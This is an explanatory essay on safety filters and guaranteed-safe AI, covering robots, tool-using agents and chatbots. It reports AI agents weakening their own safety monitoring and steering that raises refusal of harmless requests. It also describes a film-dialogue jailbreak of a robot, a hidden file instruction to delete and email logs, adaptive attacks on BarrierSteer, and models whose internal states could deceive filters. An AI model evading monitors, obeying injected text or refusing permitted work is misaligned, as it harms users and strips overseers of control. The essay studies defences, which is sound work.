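Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and theirs makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator can question an assumed braking limit of 5 m/s², but cannot easily question an assumption implicit in training data. An explicit assumption can still be false, however, and a formula in the proposal shows how much this matters.

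### What small model errors do to a guarantee

Suppose a specification covers n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a policy is provably safe in the model, Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that it is safe in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the guarantee is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. For a controller that acts ten times a second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes. A 99% guarantee over the same period would require an error probability of about 1 in 100,000 per step.

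The formula gives a minimum because it counts every model error as a failure. Many errors are harmless, so the system may be much safer. The formula also requires ε to bound the chance of an error at each step given that none has occurred so far. If ε bounds only the overall chance at each step, the errors could fall in different runs, and the guaranteed probability drops to 1 − nε, which is zero here.

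Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a short period and verifying it again before it continues. This makes each proof easier, but the risk still accumulates. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, a ten-step guarantee holds with 99% probability, but the probability that a hundred in a row all hold is about 37%, the same as for a single 1,000-step guarantee. Shorter periods help if the model is more accurate over them, or if a monitor detects an error before it does damage.

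Ammann describes one suitable design, the black-box simplex architecture. An advanced controller may act as long as the system stays where a more cautious baseline controller could recover it, so the verifier needs to check only a few steps ahead. The design is similar to Panagou's gatekeeper and likewise depends on a model.

One critic in the discussion below *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that useful cautious models are feasible, and argues that runtime monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This second point overlooks that the guarantee is conditional. Monitoring is useful because it checks whether the condition still holds, which the proof cannot do.

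### ARIA's gatekeeper and Panagou's

Dalrymple also launched Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. In his original thesis, a "gatekeeper" is an AI that works out the real-world consequences of another AI agent's behaviour and keeps that agent within agreed limits. Some frontier models would help write the world model and the specification, others would search for proofs, and a training process would turn a powerful model into a network that is easier to verify.

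Panagou's algorithm, also called gatekeeper, is far more modest. Agrawal and Panagou stress that it only simulates candidate trajectories. In the hallway simulation by Kim and colleagues, these covered up to 10 seconds of nominal control and 12 seconds of the backup policy. Engineers give the algorithm its dynamics, safe set and backup policy, whereas ARIA's gatekeeper was also supposed to help produce the model and specification. An important similarity is that Dalrymple's thesis also calls for a backup policy, which takes over when verification fails. Its guarantees hold in a wider variety of situations, but it performs somewhat less well.

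The programme has since changed direction. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled the machine-learning part because frontier models had advanced faster than he expected, and he thought many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. Ammann is now the programme's director, and Dalrymple is a technical adviser. Her thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, replaced his in May 2026. In it, she reports that £18m moved from machine learning to tools for modelling and proof. She also writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper approach has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

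According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, eight cybersecurity projects are receiving £22m, and the agency has dropped a planned second funding call for cyber-physical applications, though earlier projects in that area will run to completion. ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress, so it is not evidence that guarantees for physical systems failed, but it does mean fewer demonstrations of the kind that could have answered Dickson.

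The new thesis still includes control theory. Ammann lists control barrier functions among the certificates that the tools should handle. He also describes physical systems in which a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller are certified as a unit. The programme ends in late 2027.

### Cheaper proofs and the remaining choices

Software suits the new direction because proofs about it are becoming much easier to produce. Ammann (2026) notes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that verifying seL4, a small operating-system core of 9,300 lines of code, took about 27 person-years. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, off-the-shelf AI models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in the proof language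 Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

AI is well suited to this work because proofs are hard to find but can be checked mechanically. A small, trusted program can reject a faulty proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

No such program can check whether people have chosen the right specification. Even the zlib property is incomplete, since software that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. For a physical system, engineers must also choose a world model. An AI system could prove the braking car's theorem immediately, but only measurement can establish how well the car brakes on a wet road. Ammann acknowledges that getting specifications and assumptions right for real systems remains hard, and her programme is funding tools that help people examine them.

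Dickson expected AI to help much more with proofs than with models and specifications. In her reply to critics, Ammann predicts that AI assistants will also help with models and specifications, by suggesting parts of a model and finding cases missing from a draft specification. She would still have human experts write and audit the models with AI assistance, because full automation would let an AI's mistakes or misaligned aims into the world model.

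## Whether the guarantees extend to general-purpose learned systems

A safety filter's proof does not depend on why the controller issues a command, so the limit on the braking car's acceleration applies to a saboteur as well as a careless driver. If a filter could restrain a powerful AI system in the same way, engineers could rule out particular harms without first solving alignment.

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, give this argument its most general form. Like model predictive shielding, their filter replaces an action if a monitor predicts that the fallback policy would no longer work after it. They prove that a system that starts out safe and has an accurate monitor never enters the failure set, whatever its task policy and whatever people do within assumed limits. The filter can also treat a chatbot's statements as actions. If the chatbot is about to tell a child to put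 a bowl in the microwave, the filter would make it specify a microwave-safe bowl, since the child might otherwise pick a metal one.

Panagou's papers make no such claim. Their theorems are about machines with known equations of motion, and extending them to general-purpose systems takes five premises:

1. Sensors or software can measure the state that matters.
2. Engineers can bound the effects of each action.
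3. They can write harm down as a set of states.
4. A safe fallback is always available.
5. Every consequential action passes through the filter, and the filter stays intact.

All five hold for the braking car on a dry road with good sensors. For three less predictable systems, they require the following.

| Premise | Robot run by a foundation model | Agent that can spend money | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
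| Measurable state | Positions and shapes of nearby objects and people | Balances, permissions and earlier actions | What the user believes, feels and is about to do |
| Bounded effects | Limits on speed and force | A list of what each action can lead to | Limits on how people react to a text |
| Harm as a set of states | Collisions, but also misuse of objects | Overspending or lost data, but also bad purchases | Physical, financial or psychological injury |
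| Safe fallback | Stopping or moving away | Halting and calling a person | Refusing or giving a safer answer |
| Intact filter | A filter between the model and the motors | A filter that the agent cannot alter or avoid | A filter on every reply |

### A robot run by a foundation model

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier-function filter called AEGIS to one such model, π0.5, without retraining it. A second AI model receives an image of the scene and the instruction, and names the one object most likely to get in the way. An object detector finds that object in the image, depth cameras measure its shape, and software fits the smallest ellipsoid around the measured points. Another ellipsoid surrounds the gripper. The function h measures the gap between the two ellipsoids, and the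 usual quadratic program corrects the robot's movements to keep them apart. This correction takes about a third of a millisecond.

On a benchmark of 1,600 simulated episodes, the robot avoided collisions in 77.85% with the filter and 18.69% without it. It also completed more tasks with the filter (68.13% compared with 50.88%), partly because obstacles that the unfiltered robot knocked over often fell onto the object it was meant to pick up.

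That still leaves collisions in about 22% of episodes, despite a theorem that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle. The theorem assumes that the system has identified the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids fully enclose the real objects. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to failures of these assumptions and to parts of the arm that the filter did not cover. Sometimes the AI model named the wrong object, the detector marked the wrong region, or the software discarded too many of the measured points. The weak premise is therefore that the state is measured accurately, which depends on learned components that have no guarantee of their own. A later system, *VLPSA* (2026), aims to protect the robot's full body, but any such filter still has to locate the obstacle correctly.

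Better perception would not solve hazards that depend on meaning. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, point out that a physical filter cannot detect when handing over a knife is dangerous. A barrier function for the distance between the gripper and a person's hand has the same value whether the handle or the blade points at the person. Engineers could add a constraint on the blade's direction, but they would need another to keep soft toys off hot stoves, and more for hazards that nobody has listed. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes how researchers presented instructions as film dialogue to get a chatbot-controlled robot to deliver an explosive device, which a robot can do without colliding with anything.

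One partial answer is to translate instructions into physical limits. In *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025), a language model turns an instruction such as "be quiet around the patient's bed" into a buffer distance and speed limits, which a filter then enforces. The filter can only be as good as this translation, since a robot could keep its distance, move slowly and still beep. The researchers also acknowledge that their filter does not formally guarantee lasting safety, because it looks only a short way ahead and tries only a random sample of manoeuvres.

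Stopping is a good fallback for most slow robots, but not for one that is carrying a hot pan when a child walks into its path. For such cases, Kim, Chen and colleagues propose one gate that screens plans for meaning and intent, and a second that enforces physical limits. In their hypothetical example, the software recognises the burn hazard and widens the zone around the child from 0.3 m to 1 m, and the second gate slows the robot and reroutes it. Even if the second gate can guarantee that distance, the system still relies on a fallible model to judge that the distance is needed.

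### An agent that can spend money

Software agents act by calling tools, such as a file editor or a payment service. In some respects they are easier to filter than robots. An account balance is an exact number, and a payment service can decline any purchase that exceeds the budget. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists spending caps alongside narrow permissions and human approval for irreversible actions. A cap limits the loss without needing a classifier to recognise it. But it doesn't limit what the money buys, so an agent could stay within budget and still pay a fraudster.

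Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, designed a filter for a broader range of irreversible actions. They reduce the agent's history to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it can write files and whether it has confirmation for the task. From logs of past tasks, they estimate how likely each type of tool call is to lead from one combination of facts to another, with a margin of error. The risk of harm within k steps of state s is then at most

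V_k(s) = max Σ q(s′) V_{k−1}(s′),

where the maximum is over all permitted calls and all probabilities q that are consistent with the logs. V is always 1 in harmful states and 0 after a halt, and V₀ is 0 in every other state. The filter forbids calls until the bound for the whole task falls below a chosen level, such as 5%.

Because the formula assumes the worst permitted call at every step, the bound holds for any controller. An operator can switch to a new language model without recalculating the bound, as long as the tools, permissions and definition of harm stay the same. But the filter has to be very cautious. Suppose a call has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful, and the logs contain 10,000 uses without harm. If the filter covers 100 combinations of state and call at 95% confidence, the method still allows for a risk of harm of about 2% per use.

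The researchers tested the filter in a simulated file system with a scripted agent and six versions of the language model Qwen2.5. Each completed 150 episodes, and in 39 of these a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, the largest model caused harm in about a fifth of its episodes. With it, neither the scripted agent nor any of the models caused harm in any of the 1,050 episodes. The logs used to build the filter contained no examples of these harms, but the filter still blocked them because it treats any call not previously observed in a given state as potentially harmful.

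This is the closest match among these systems to Panagou's kind of guarantee, and its assumptions are close to the five premises. Halting must always be possible and safe, although an agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable. The list of facts must also include everything that affects what happens next. When Baheri and Wei deleted the fact about confirmation, a statistical test on the logs detected a problem. They stress that passing this test does not prove the list is complete.

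Where halting is unsafe, a filter needs a way to recover. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, trained a small language model called ReGuard to do this. They define failure by its outcome, such as a collision or an overspent budget, and disregard how the agent words its output. If ℓ is the distance from failure, ReGuard estimates

V = max over policies of (min over time of ℓ),

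which is the smallest margin that the best possible policy would leave. If V is negative, failure is no longer avoidable.

In a simulated driving task, the agent read a description of the road and steered around obstacles. When ReGuard chose the actions, the car reached its goal in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 85.2% for a policy with direct access to the car's true position. In a shopping task, the agent had to get the total of an overfull cart below $50 before checkout and could remove only a few items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training, while three Llama models succeeded with four or five.

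ReGuard defines failure as harm itself, but its monitor only estimates whether harm will follow. In the driving task, the monitor allowed 44% of the actions from which ReGuard's own recovery policy would fail, which is the error a safety filter most needs to avoid. Training also requires a simulator that reports harm reliably, which Pandya and colleagues call an open challenge in many domains. A programmed spending cap would enforce a simple budget more reliably than any of these models.

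### A chatbot

The premises are weakest for a chatbot, because its operator cannot see most of the harm it can do. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish true failures, in which a person's critical need goes unmet, from those that the AI system can infer. Their theorem guarantees only that the system avoids the failures it can infer, and these may not include the harm to a user who is hurt by a racist remark but never mentions it.

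The effects of words are also hard to bound because they depend on how people respond. Pandya and colleagues tested this with a second language model playing a driver who receives advice from ReGuard. They gave ReGuard the correct manoeuvre in its prompt, so it only had to persuade the driver. Its advice raised the rate of safe arrivals from 44.9% to 64.2%, and from 26.4% to 41.6% when the driver listened only to urgent warnings. A chatbot can say almost nothing if its designers allow for every possible reaction, and ruling some reactions out makes the guarantee depend on an assumption about people. Refusing to answer is nearly always possible, but it can harm someone who urgently needs first-aid instructions.

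Researchers who apply barrier functions to text therefore usually use a classifier's score as a proxy for harm. A language model represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a vector that it transforms layer by layer. In *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025) treat the layers as time, so these vectors move like the state of a physical system. They assume a controller can steer the first vector at will. The last vector determines the next token, and a classifier gives the resulting text a toxicity score c. The barrier function is h = γ − c, where γ is the highest acceptable score.

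Steering the first vector changes how the last one moves only indirectly, through attention, which lets tokens influence each other. The input therefore appears only in the second derivative of h, just as acceleration appears in the second derivative of the car's distance from the obstacle. Silvestre and colleagues prove that, for almost every setting of the model's attention weights, the controller can push the last vector in any direction. Almost any smooth score can then serve as a CBF. The main condition is that the score has no flat spots on or outside the boundary of the safe set, so that some push always lowers it.

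Because the theorem holds for almost any score, it also holds for a bad one. If the classifier rates a politely worded fraud as harmless, the filter will let it through and the proof will still be correct. The proof also allows a steering input of any size, which would be unrealistic for a car and may be for a language model too. The paper contains no experiments and leaves out the design of the controller.

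*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method. It trains small neural networks to distinguish a language model's hidden states (its internal vectors) for safe answers from those for unsafe ones. The networks' outputs serve as barrier functions, and a formula pushes the hidden state back towards the safe side when it leaves. A second formula combines several barriers and defines the same safe set as Black and Panagou's H with equal weights. The table gives the percentage of attacks that produced a harmful answer.

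| Model | Standard attacks, original model | Standard attacks, BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, original model | Adaptive attack, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 | 0.8 | 74.0 | 19.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 | 1.3 | 72.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 | 0.7 | 62.0 | 24.8 |

The researchers also used the nine standard attack methods to create the training data, though with different harmful requests. They left out the adaptive attack, which optimises its prompts against the defended model. That attack still succeeded about a fifth of the time or more on three of the four models. Stronger steering cut its success rate on Qwen2-1.5B to 1.3%, but the model then refused 70% of the harmless requests in one test, up from 29%.

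Another classifier judged whether each answer was harmful, so these results also concern a classifier's labels. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on whether the learned barriers capture the intended property, and that it covers hidden states but not, strictly, the text.

### What a filter leaves to alignment

Bajcsy and Fisac treat people's values as the objective an AI system pursues and their critical needs as constraints on it. A filter enforces only the constraints, so a system with a misspecified goal can pursue it anywhere inside the safe set. Filtering is still progress when the constraints are easier to write than the goal, as they are for collisions and budgets. But for a constraint such as "do not harm the user", designers face much the same specification problem they hoped to avoid.

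Learned constraints are also weaker because classifiers make mistakes, and a system trained to complete tasks may find the unsafe actions that a classifier wrongly approves. A barrier-function proof covers even the worst possible controller, so a more capable controller cannot get around it if the model and the safe set are right. A system can exploit a classifier's mistakes without intending to deceive, if it is optimised hard enough against the classifier. The adaptive attack on BarrierSteer is a small example of such a search, although it was carried out by an attacker rather than by the system itself.

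Deception matters most when the filter gets its information from the system it is supposed to limit. A robot's distance sensor gives the same reading whatever the language model writes. But Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem is about the AI system's internal state, and BarrierSteer also uses hidden states. A system whose internal state misrepresents the situation could therefore pass either filter. Kim, Chen and colleagues recommend that a guardrail share no parameters or training objectives with the model it monitors, and that it normally avoid relying on the model's internal representations.

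A filter also cannot prevent harm through channels that the state description omits. A warehouse robot with a perfect collision filter could still mislead a worker through its speaker, and an agent with a spending cap could still leak a password. The state description may also omit the filter itself. The theorems treat the filter as fixed, which is reasonable for a car's braking controller but less so for an agent that can access its operator's computers. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers OpenAI's October disclosure that agents running its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

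Control theorists can reply that a filter is worth having even if it solves none of these problems, because it prevents the harms that engineers can define. Kim, Chen and colleagues want an enforceable layer, in addition to training, that limits the consequences of a foundation model's bad outputs. They do not expect such guardrails to make the model intrinsically safer. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper on language-model agents, uses CBFs in the last of its three layers. That layer guarantees that the machine will not collide or use excessive force, provided that the layer above keeps the machine's speed and operating conditions within set limits.

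Layered safety checks help most when they fail in different cases. Two checks that each miss 10% of dangerous actions together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they miss the same ones. Kim, Chen and colleagues warn that a guardrail built on a foundation model may share training data, and therefore failures, with the model it checks. A fixed force limit on a robot arm uses no training data. It protects people from a hard blow whether the model's dangerous command comes from an error or a harmful goal, but it does not stop the arm from handing someone a knife blade first.
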